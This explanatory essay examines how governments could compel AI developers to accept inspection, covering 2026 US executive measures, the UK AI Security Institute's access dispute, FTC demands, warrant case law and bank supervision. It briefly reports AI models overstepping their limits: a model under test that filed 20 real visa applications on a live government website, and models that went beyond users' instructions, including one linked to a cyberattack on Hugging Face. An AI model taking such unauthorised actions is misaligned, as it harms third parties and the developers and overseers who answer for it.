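# How states and international bodies can compel private AI developers to accept inspection and intervention

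## Consent, compulsion and the present position of AI developers

States routinely inspect private companies. Tax offices demand ledgers, food inspectors enter kitchens, and bank supervisors read confidential loan files. A company that refuses can lose money or its licence, and authorities can take over a failing bank. In the United States and Britain, however, inspection of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, has depended mostly on consent. Outsiders test their models and learn about their accidents mostly because the developers have agreed to it. The European Union has given its Commission legal powers over model providers. Elsewhere, a government that wanted to examine a new model before release in late 2026 would normally have needed the developer's consent.

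### The parts of compulsion

Compulsion requires five things. An official needs a legal power, normally from a statute, to make a demand. The state needs jurisdiction over the target. The official must address the demand to a particular company as an order. Refusal must carry a sanction, such as a fine, contempt of court or the loss of a licence. Finally, the state needs the physical or economic means to enforce the order against a company that would rather be punished than comply. Those means may be officers who can enter its premises, banks that will freeze its accounts, network operators that will block its service, or a market too valuable for the company to leave.

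Jurisdiction is a particular difficulty with AI because a handful of companies in one or two countries serve users around the world. A state can often write rules for a foreign company that sells to its residents. But its power to carry out orders, called enforcement jurisdiction, is generally limited to its own territory unless another state agrees. For example, a British order alone does not entitle a British official to enter an office in San Francisco.

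The measures that a state might order run, from mildest to strongest, roughly like this:

- An information demand makes the company hand over documents, answer questions or report events. If a court or regulator can enforce the demand against a party that refuses, it is compulsory process.
- Evaluation access lets an outsider test a model. It may mean no more than a login, or it may extend to the source code, the hosting systems and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make the model work.
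- On-site inspection brings officials onto the premises to look, copy, sample or question staff.
- An imposed auditor or monitor is an outsider whom the state appoints, or makes the company hire, and who keeps watching after the inspectors would have gone home.
- A restriction order limits, suspends or withdraws a product or service.
- Takeover removes the people in charge. Its best-known form is receivership, in which an official takes legal control of a failed firm and replaces its management.

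The ranking is rough. A restriction order that lasts a day may burden a developer less than a monitor who stays for three years. Evaluation access may be one of the harder measures to enforce, though it looks mild. Officers can seize documents without the owner's help, but to test a model they need someone to supply working credentials, enough computing power and the right version, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. An unwilling developer therefore has many ways to make the test useless.

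### Whose consent

Consent to oversight can come from a company or from a state. A company consents when it signs an agreement with a testing body, or lets inspectors in without insisting on a warrant. A state consents when it ratifies a treaty, or when it agrees to the presence of foreign inspectors or troops on its territory (host-state consent, on which peacekeeping missions normally depend).

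A treaty usually requires the state's consent but not the company's. Once the government ratifies the treaty and passes a matching domestic law, a factory owner must admit the inspectors even if the owner objects. In some circumstances the UN Security Council can also act without the state's consent, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states and authorise sanctions or force against them.

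A company that resists a government's demand seldom refuses outright. It can answer only part of the question, and an official who does not know what the files contain may never notice the gap. It can delay, which is effective because a test of last year's model reveals little about this year's. It can exercise its right to go to court, where judges sometimes agree that the official overreached. It can also move staff, servers or model weights abroad, or stop serving the country. Fines work tolerably well against open refusal, less well against partial answers, and hardly at all against a company that has left and keeps no assets in the country.

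### Executive Order 14409

In the United States, federal testing of frontier models before release depends on the developer's consent. President Donald Trump set up the arrangement on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3, agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, then determines which models count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to select those partners.

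Trump limited all this in section 3(c), which states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. This does not forbid such a requirement under another law, and section 5(a) leaves every agency's existing legal authority unchanged. That reservation matters because the US government used export controls against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in the same month.

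Measured against the five parts, the order sets up a programme of evaluation access but gives agencies no power to demand access and no sanction for developers that decline. The Congressional Research Service (2026) warned Congress in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that this voluntary structure may leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that developers have a reason to stay out, because those that take part may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and results in the company's own adversarial tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, access to major new models before and after release, but those agreements did not cover every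 frontier developer either.

A White House official told the news site Semafor that agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House was about to brief Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had not yet seen the details, and that officials would not comment on whether they planned to publish the framework. A developer not included in the briefing might therefore have had to decide whether to join without being able to read it.

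### The British institute and the White House request

The American scheme depends only on whether the company agrees. In September 2026, Britain learned that a company's home government may also try to influence access to its models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release on a voluntary basis. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

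The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, and a senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies". Neither company confirmed the story. They did not reply to Kelly before publication, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, so there is fairly good evidence that the request was made.

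The companies' response is less certain. Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Mint took this as a sign that Anthropic was following the request. But Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had already told a parliamentary committee in a letter earlier in the month that the institute did not have the model, so Anthropic may have had its own reasons for not providing it. De Zoete also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

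In this episode the White House made a request, and none of these reports mentions a legal order behind it. Still, a request carries more weight when it comes from a government that has already restricted a company's releases. Business Standard noted that earlier in the year this government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. The institute had much less leverage, because its access depended on agreement and it had no legal order to enforce when American officials interfered.

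The White House reversed its request that American AI developers not share models with Britain in under three weeks. Developers could again give Britain early access without angering the administration, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October, carried by The Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the restored access the next day. When Bloomberg asked how long it would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He also said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. His answer fairly describes access by consent, which can work well for years but can be ended by either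 the developer or its government.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the request and its reversal, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments at length. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and will ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator will each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems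 they reveal.

External auditing under the accord is weaker than it sounds because each company chooses its own auditor and testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments gives the government a right to read them. A developer that did not sign the accord has no obligations under it.

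*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed, however, that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

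The accord gained deadlines on 3 December, when administration officials met the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but CNA reported no penalty for a company that has not.

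### A duty to report, with no sanction

The White House came closest to the language of command in October. On 4 October, Trump announced a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Its first case came within days. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model submitted the real form on a live State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic reported the episode itself.

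The task force responded that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm. It described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarises an Axios report. The statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, and Aydogan's summary mentions no statute. The task force's leaders also warned companies that late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), but they did not say what would follow.

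Officials' later remarks suggest that the duty was not yet a legal one. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. It assigned Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, to design the process by which developers would report incidents. The next day NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. In an interview on 17 October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, said that Americans wanted to know the government was "the cop on the beat". Yet MeriTalk (2026), reporting the same interview, said the task force was still considering mandatory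 reporting. Anthropic had come forward voluntarily, so it is not yet known what happens to a developer that does not.

The task force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. Stan counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027.

Prosecutors and state governments already hold separate powers. On 5 November the US Department of Justice announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists guidance on prosecutions and on evaluating compliance measures among the task force's duties, though much of the founding memorandum concerns foreign actors and fraudsters who misuse AI. The announcement created no new right to inspect developers.

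California went to court on 16 November, alleging in *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). The allegations remain unproven, but a lawsuit that survives its early stages lets the state demand internal documents and sworn testimony, and a judge can punish a refusal. Because these powers concern conduct already in dispute, an official who wants to inspect a company before anything has gone wrong needs a different authority.

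## Entering business premises in the United States: Marshall v. Barlow's

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets American workplace-safety inspectors enter a business at reasonable times, examine machines and materials, and question staff in private, even if nothing has gone wrong there. The Act did not require a warrant, and in 1975 the head of a small Idaho firm refused to let an inspector in without one. The Supreme Court's ruling in his case is still the basic rule for official on-site inspections of American AI companies.

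### The refusal in Pocatello

On 11 September 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) entered the customer area of Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello. He showed his credentials to the firm's president, Ferrol "Bill" Barlow, and asked to see the working areas. Barlow asked whether anyone had complained about the company. The inspector said no, and explained that the agency's selection process had picked it. Barlow then asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow refused to let him into the working areas, citing the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches.

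Justice Byron White gave this account in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978). The Secretary of Labor obtained a court order for the inspection in December 1975. Barlow refused again when officials presented it in January, and he sued to stop the searches. A three-judge court sided with him, and in May 1978 the Supreme Court did too, by five votes to three. By then, he had kept the inspectors out for more than two and a half years. Much of that time was spent on a constitutional question that the Court has now settled, so a company that did the same today could not expect to delay an inspection nearly as long.

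White relied on two precedents from 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant turned away housing inspectors, and in *See v. City of Seattle*, the owner of a locked warehouse turned away a fire inspector. The Court held in both cases that the officials needed a warrant, even though they were enforcing safety codes and not investigating crimes. White also noted that the Fourth Amendment grew largely out of the colonists' experience with British customs officers, who had broad power to search for smuggled goods, and that merchants had been among the angriest. He thought it untenable to claim that the amendment was meant to leave business premises unprotected.

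But the warrant that Barlow's won the right to demand is easier to get than a criminal search warrant. For a criminal warrant, police must show probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. A safety agency planning a routine visit has no particular reason to suspect the firm, so it could never meet that standard. The Court therefore accepted a lower showing for an administrative warrant. The agency can point to evidence of a violation, or it can show that it picked the business under a general plan "derived from neutral sources". White's examples were how employees are spread across industries in an area and how often the agency wants to search each part of it. The Secretary had not met even this lower standard, because his application described the visit as part of an inspection programme without explaining the programme or why Barlow's fell within it.

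The Secretary's main objection was that inspections would lose the element of surprise if they required warrants, because an owner who turned an inspector away could fix or hide many hazards before the inspector returned. White replied that the agency could ask a judge for a warrant *ex parte*, without telling the owner, and then return unannounced. He doubted that the requirement would overburden the courts, since he expected most businesses to keep consenting and the Secretary had shown no widespread pattern of refusal. Requiring a warrant would also let a neutral official check why the agency had chosen the firm and let the owner know how far the search could go.

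Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, argued that inspectors did not need a warrant and that a judge could not issue one without probable cause. A routine inspection does not rest on suspicion about the premises, so in his view it could never meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements for a warrant. He would have asked only whether the inspection programme was reasonable, and he thought it was. His objection has some force, because an administrative warrant authorises a search without any specific suspicion. But requiring one does stop an inspector from choosing a firm out of spite.

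Two smaller points in the judgment matter more for an AI company than for a plumbing firm. The Court rejected the Secretary's claim that inspectors could go through a firm's records without a warrant, and it advised particular care in defining a search that involves documents. It also noted that employees remain free to report what they see at work and that the government may use what they report, so an agency without a warrant can still hear from a worried engineer.

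White tried to confine the holding to OSHA, but *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) argued that his constitutional reasoning seemed to apply equally to other statutes that allow warrantless inspections, including environmental ones. In workplace safety, the rule is now routine. *Workplace Inspections*, a training page from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, says that OSHA inspectors need either the employer's consent or a warrant.

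### Trades that need no warrant

White left in place an exception for closely regulated industries, where some inspections need no warrant. The theory is that anyone who enters such a trade knows it is subject to inspection.

The exception began with alcohol. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents who suspected a caterer of breaking the liquor tax laws broke the lock on his storeroom when he refused to open it. The Court accepted that Congress could authorise warrantless inspections of liquor dealers, but held that the agents had no right to break in because Congress had chosen to fine dealers who refused. Even where officials need no warrant, a fine may therefore be their only remedy when an owner refuses entry, unless the statute gives them further powers.

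The Court also allowed warrantless inspections of gun dealers in *United States v. Biswell* (1972) and of mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). It was reassured that the mining law required inspections of underground mines at least four times a year, so owners knew what to expect, and that inspectors could not force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the Secretary of Labor had to go to court for an injunction, and the owner could object there.

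The test that courts use today comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars without a warrant. If a trade is closely regulated, the government must still show three things:

1. It has a substantial interest behind the regulation.
2. It needs inspections without a warrant to make the regulation work.
3. The statute makes inspections certain and regular enough to stand in for a warrant, so that owners know officials will come and officials cannot search whenever they like.

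The junkyard owner had a reasonable argument that New York's rules were too recent to count as a tradition. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that cars were fairly new too, and that car dismantling was a branch of the general junk and second-hand trade, which New York had regulated closely for many years. New York's highest court rejected the whole exception under the state's own constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). A state inspector there may therefore need a warrant where a federal inspector would not.

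By this point the exception seemed broad enough to cover a great many businesses, but the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed it in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators sued and won by five votes to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected mainly that police could arrest an owner on the spot for refusing. Before facing a penalty, the owner must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand, which is known as precompliance review. This review is required only when an owner objects, and Sotomayor expected objections to be rare.

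Los Angeles argued that hotels were closely regulated and so fell outside this rule. Sotomayor answered that in 45 years the Court had treated only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. She added that hotels were not inherently dangerous. They needed licences and had to change the sheets between guests, but so many businesses face ordinary rules like these that nearly every trade would count as closely regulated.

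Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the list of four industries proved very little, because the Supreme Court chooses its cases and lower courts do not. Lower courts had added pharmacies, massage parlours, commercial fishing, day-care centres, nursing homes, jewellers, barbershops and rabbit dealers. Scalia also argued that the exception depended on what people expected when they went into a business, not on how dangerous it was. Sotomayor's view won the majority, and on the day of the decision Little concluded in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the Court appeared to have restricted the exception. Lower courts have not abandoned their longer list, however. In a later challenge by a California massage business, summarised on the legal research site Midpage, the judges held that *Patel* did not control and that the city owed the owner no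 precompliance review.

### Demanding documents instead

An agency that wants records seldom needs to enter a building. It can issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand that doesn't require a judge's prior approval. Sotomayor cited a 2002 Justice Department count of about 335 such subpoena powers held by federal agencies.

Two Supreme Court cases made subpoenas easy to enforce. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to hand over records to officials checking compliance with the minimum-wage law. The Court held that a demand for papers is not a search in the ordinary sense, because no officer enters the premises or looks through files. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers refused to report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on whether they were obeying an earlier order. The Court said that an agency may investigate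 on suspicion alone, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. A judge considers only whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the demand is reasonably definite and whether the information is relevant, so companies rarely win.

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its usual tool is the civil investigative demand, with which it can require documents, physical items, written answers and sworn testimony. Between the demand and any punishment the FTC has to go through several steps:

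- The commissioners pass a resolution authorising the investigation, and one of them signs the demand.
- The company's lawyers meet FTC staff and try to narrow it. Objections that they do not raise here they generally lose.
- Within 20 days of receiving the demand, or before the date for answering if that comes sooner, the company may petition the commissioners to limit or quash it. The petition suspends the deadline for the disputed parts, and the FTC normally makes it public.
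- If the commissioners reject the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal district court to enforce the demand. The judge applies the *Morton Salt* test.
- If the judge orders the company to comply and it does not, the judge can punish it for contempt.

A company therefore faces no penalty for refusing a demand until a judge has reviewed it, which satisfies *Patel*. A developer can also withhold documents for months by contesting every step.

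### The demands on OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 the FTC used this power on the two best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 30 September a spokesperson confirmed that they were among the AI companies it was investigating over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Both companies had disclosed cases in which their models went beyond users' instructions. In July, OpenAI had admitted that its models were behind a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

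The FTC sent formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Axios first reported the demands, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Axios reporting relayed in Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), and covered documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Axios's source expected other organisations to receive demands too. The source also said the FTC planned to question top executives at both companies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

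At Anthropic this happened within two weeks. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but would not confirm whether OpenAI's leaders were among them, as UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* also reported. The same day, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market. It warned investors that the investigation could bring substantial costs and force changes to its models' design, as Infobae recounted. A company about to go public has an extra reason to avoid a court fight with a regulator.

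OpenAI promised to work constructively with the FTC. If the companies received the demands the day the FTC sent them, the usual deadline for petitioning to quash them was 3 November, though officials can extend it. None of these accounts mentions a petition. By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony, so it is still unclear how hard it would press a developer that refused.

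The two companies had already received a compulsory demand in January 2024, when the FTC ordered OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to answer questions about their partnerships within 45 days. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study a market without accusing anyone.

Alongside the voluntary arrangements of 2026, the FTC can already compel developers to answer questions and hand over documents, without any new law. But its questions must relate to its own field, and a misleading safety claim is easier to connect to consumer protection than a model's usefulness to a weapons laboratory is. A demand for documents also works best for information that somebody has already written down, since a developer that never ran a test has no results to hand over.

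### An inspector at a developer's door

Suppose Congress went further and passed a law that let federal inspectors enter any frontier developer's offices at reasonable times to examine its systems and records. Like the 1970 act, the law does not mention warrants. An inspector arrives at a developer's office in San Francisco and shows her credentials. The company's lawyer asks for a warrant and, because the inspector has none, sends her away.

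Under *Barlow's* the lawyer is within her rights unless AI development is a closely regulated industry. The government could make a fair case that it is. Sotomayor excluded hotels partly because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". It would be hard to say the same of AI systems whose own makers have reported break-ins at other companies. The industry's youth need not defeat the government's case either, given how the Court treated junkyards. And a company that went on training frontier models after the law passed would know that inspectors might visit, and that expectation is what mattered to Scalia.

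The developer has the better of this argument, I would expect a court to say, at least for now.

Software did not grow out of a trade that the government had supervised for years, as car dismantling did in New York. Frontier developers need no federal licence to train a model, and the consumer-protection laws that apply to them apply to nearly everyone else too. The new law also cannot easily create the tradition of regulation on which it depends. Sotomayor remarked that Los Angeles had been wise not to argue that its hotel ordinance by itself made hotels closely regulated.

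If the government did persuade a judge on that point, it would still have to satisfy all three parts of the *Burger* test. It would have little trouble showing a substantial interest. This law fails the regularity requirement because it sets no schedule, but Congress could fix that by requiring, for example, an inspection every quarter.

The government would have the most difficulty showing that inspections without a warrant are necessary. It would argue that a developer can delete logs or swap one version of a model for another in minutes, long before an inspector returns with a warrant. In *Patel* the Court rejected much the same argument about falsified hotel registers, because police could get a warrant in advance or guard the register until a hearing. Guarding would work less well at an AI developer, where staff can alter files on a server in another state while an officer watches the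 front desk. But getting warrants in advance would be easier than it was for hotels. Scalia worried about the burden of getting warrants for more than 2,000 hotels in Los Angeles, whereas an agency that inspected a handful of frontier developers could get one before every visit. Even if the agency needs surprise visits, then, it would be difficult to argue that it cannot get warrants for them.

The lawyer would therefore delay the inspection only briefly. The agency could write a plan to visit every developer above a stated size twice a year, take the plan to a judge, and return unannounced with an administrative warrant. There are so few companies that it would not have to choose among them. If the company refused again, it would risk being held in contempt, which the government sought against Barlow when he defied the court's order.

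A warrant lets an inspector enter the premises, but she still cannot test a model properly without the company's cooperation. American courts have not settled how much help a judge can demand from an unwilling technology company. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple objected, and the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts resolved the dispute. If Congress wants evaluation access, it would do well to write a duty to assist into the statute, with a penalty that applies only after precompliance review.

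### Property, secrets and speech

A developer that lost on the Fourth Amendment could try other parts of the Constitution. The government must pay when it takes private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by requiring farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, even though their access was intermittent.

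Chief Justice John Roberts set out exceptions to protect inspections. He wrote that a government may generally make access for health and safety inspections a condition of a licence or permit, and that an owner never had a right to keep out an official carrying out a reasonable search. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, doubted that these exceptions would cover every inspection programme. The licence exception does not help a government inspect AI developers while they need no licence, but Roberts's point about reasonable searches covers an inspector with a valid warrant. The objection is stronger against an outside auditor stationed permanently in the developer's office, because a private person with a standing right to enter is rather like a union organiser.

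Trade secrets are also property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a pesticide maker objected that the Environmental Protection Agency could disclose the company's test data and use them to assess rivals' products. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute had guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, and the Court held that breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 the company had no such claim, because it knew the new rules and still submitted its data to register its products. Even where there was a taking, the company could seek compensation but could not block the programme.

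AI developers would answer that they are not seeking a registration or any other favour. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could offer in exchange for a constitutional right. This is a good argument against a law that made model weights public or gave them to competitors. It is much weaker against an inspector who reads a secret and keeps it confidential, and federal employees who leak trade secrets already commit a crime. The practical worry is theft, because compensation would not make the weights secret again if someone stole a copy from a government office. A developer could therefore reasonably ask inspectors to run their tests on its own machines.

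The current dispute is about speech. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It claims that the law compels it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets, and is too vague, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its brief, according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*.

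Much depends on how strictly the appeals judges examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, and argues that California is discriminating against its viewpoint. The trial judge used an intermediate test, which requires the state to have a valid interest in the information. California wants an even more lenient test and says the summaries help consumers decide what to buy. The state claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency (quoted in Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). Transformer warned that a broad ruling for xAI on speech could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including California's and New York's rules for frontier developers, while a win on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage.

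Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to an ingredient label. They point out that the law does not require developers to reveal source code or model weights, and that food, drug and car makers once resisted disclosure with similar arguments. They are not neutral, since Rashkovich's organisation filed a brief against xAI. Their claim that courts have consistently rejected such arguments is too strong. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A list of datasets is more factual than those reports, which helps California's case.

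*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the judges heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later. Whatever they decide, xAI is objecting to being made to address the public. An inspector who reads the same training records in private doesn't require the company to publish anything, and agencies have collected confidential reports from businesses since long before *Morton Salt*. xAI's theory would be stronger against a law that made a developer publish inspectors' findings under its own name.

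## Examining and taking over a bank: Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners routinely read confidential business records and need no warrant. American regulators can also dismiss a bank's executives, order it to change its practices, and take it over if it fails. Few other private firms face such complete and regular state power. Regulators had all these powers over Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mainly technology companies and their investors, but it still collapsed in March 2023, two days after announcing a large loss.

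### Why a bank cannot refuse

A bank needs a charter, a government's permission to operate, before it can open. SVB got its charter from California. It was also a member of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its customers' deposits up to $250,000 each. The charter, Fed membership and deposit insurance were all conditional on regular examination. Owners therefore consent to inspection when they set up a bank, and they cannot keep the bank if they withdraw that consent.

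Since the 1930s, federal law has made it a crime to take deposits from the public without submitting to examination, so a company cannot legally avoid examination by taking deposits without a bank charter. The U.S. Code's *Termination of status as insured depository institution* lets some banks leave the federal deposit insurance system on 90 days' notice, but not state-chartered members of the Federal Reserve such as SVB.

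Unlike workplace inspectors, bank examiners would not need a warrant if a bank turned them away. Under federal law, refusing to show an examiner the books is one of the grounds for putting a bank into receivership. A banker who wants to resist will therefore do better to dispute the examiners' conclusions or fix problems slowly than to refuse them access.

### From a finding to an order

Examiners visit each bank and monitor its finances remotely between visits. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, they score it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity (its ability to pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisory measures generally become harsher as the scores worsen.

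A dedicated team of supervisors monitors a large bank all year. The team meets managers regularly and reads their internal risk reports, according to the Federal Reserve. After SVB's parent group passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco expanded its team from about 8 people to a planned 20, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure.

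When the team finds a problem, it sends the bank a supervisory finding, known as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". A finding carries no penalty of its own. If the bank does not fix the problem, regulators have stronger measures:

- A memorandum of understanding is an informal agreement in which the bank promises specific repairs.
- A cease-and-desist order makes the bank stop an unsafe practice and undo the damage. The bank normally gets a hearing first, but regulators can issue a temporary order at once if waiting would cause serious harm. Federal judges can enforce either kind.
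- A removal order takes a director or officer out of the bank for serious misconduct, and can keep that person out of banking for good.
- Regulators can also impose daily fines or, in the worst cases, end the bank's deposit insurance.

### Prompt corrective action

Regulators choose whether to use those measures, and in the 1980s they often waited too long. They let insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping the institutions would recover, and taxpayers paid for the extra losses. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, rules that require regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is roughly what would remain for the owners if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the insurance fund.

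The U.S. Code puts a floor under only the lowest threshold, which must be at least 2% of assets, and leaves the other numbers to regulators. They use several ratios. The simplest, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. Take a bank with $1,000 million in assets, $930 million in deposits and therefore $70 million in capital. As its borrowers default, it moves down through the categories like this (amounts in millions of dollars):

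| Losses so far | Assets | Capital | Ratio | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | Well capitalised (5% or more) |
| 25 | 975 | 45 | 4.6% | Adequately capitalised (4% or more) |
| 35 | 965 | 35 | 3.6% | Undercapitalised (below 4%) |
| 45 | 955 | 25 | 2.6% | Significantly undercapitalised (below 3%) |
| 53 | 947 | 17 | 1.8% | Critically undercapitalised (2% or less) |

At 3.6%, the bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to decide on it. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5% of the bank's assets (about $48 million here) or the shortfall, whichever is smaller. The bank may not pay dividends and, until the regulator accepts the plan, generally may not grow, open branches or start new lines of business.

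At 2.6%, the regulator must normally make the bank sell new shares or find a buyer, and must limit the interest it offers depositors. The bank needs permission to pay its senior executives bonuses. The regulator can also make it dismiss directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised. Anyone dismissed this way has 10 days to petition for reinstatement, and must prove that their staying would materially strengthen the bank.

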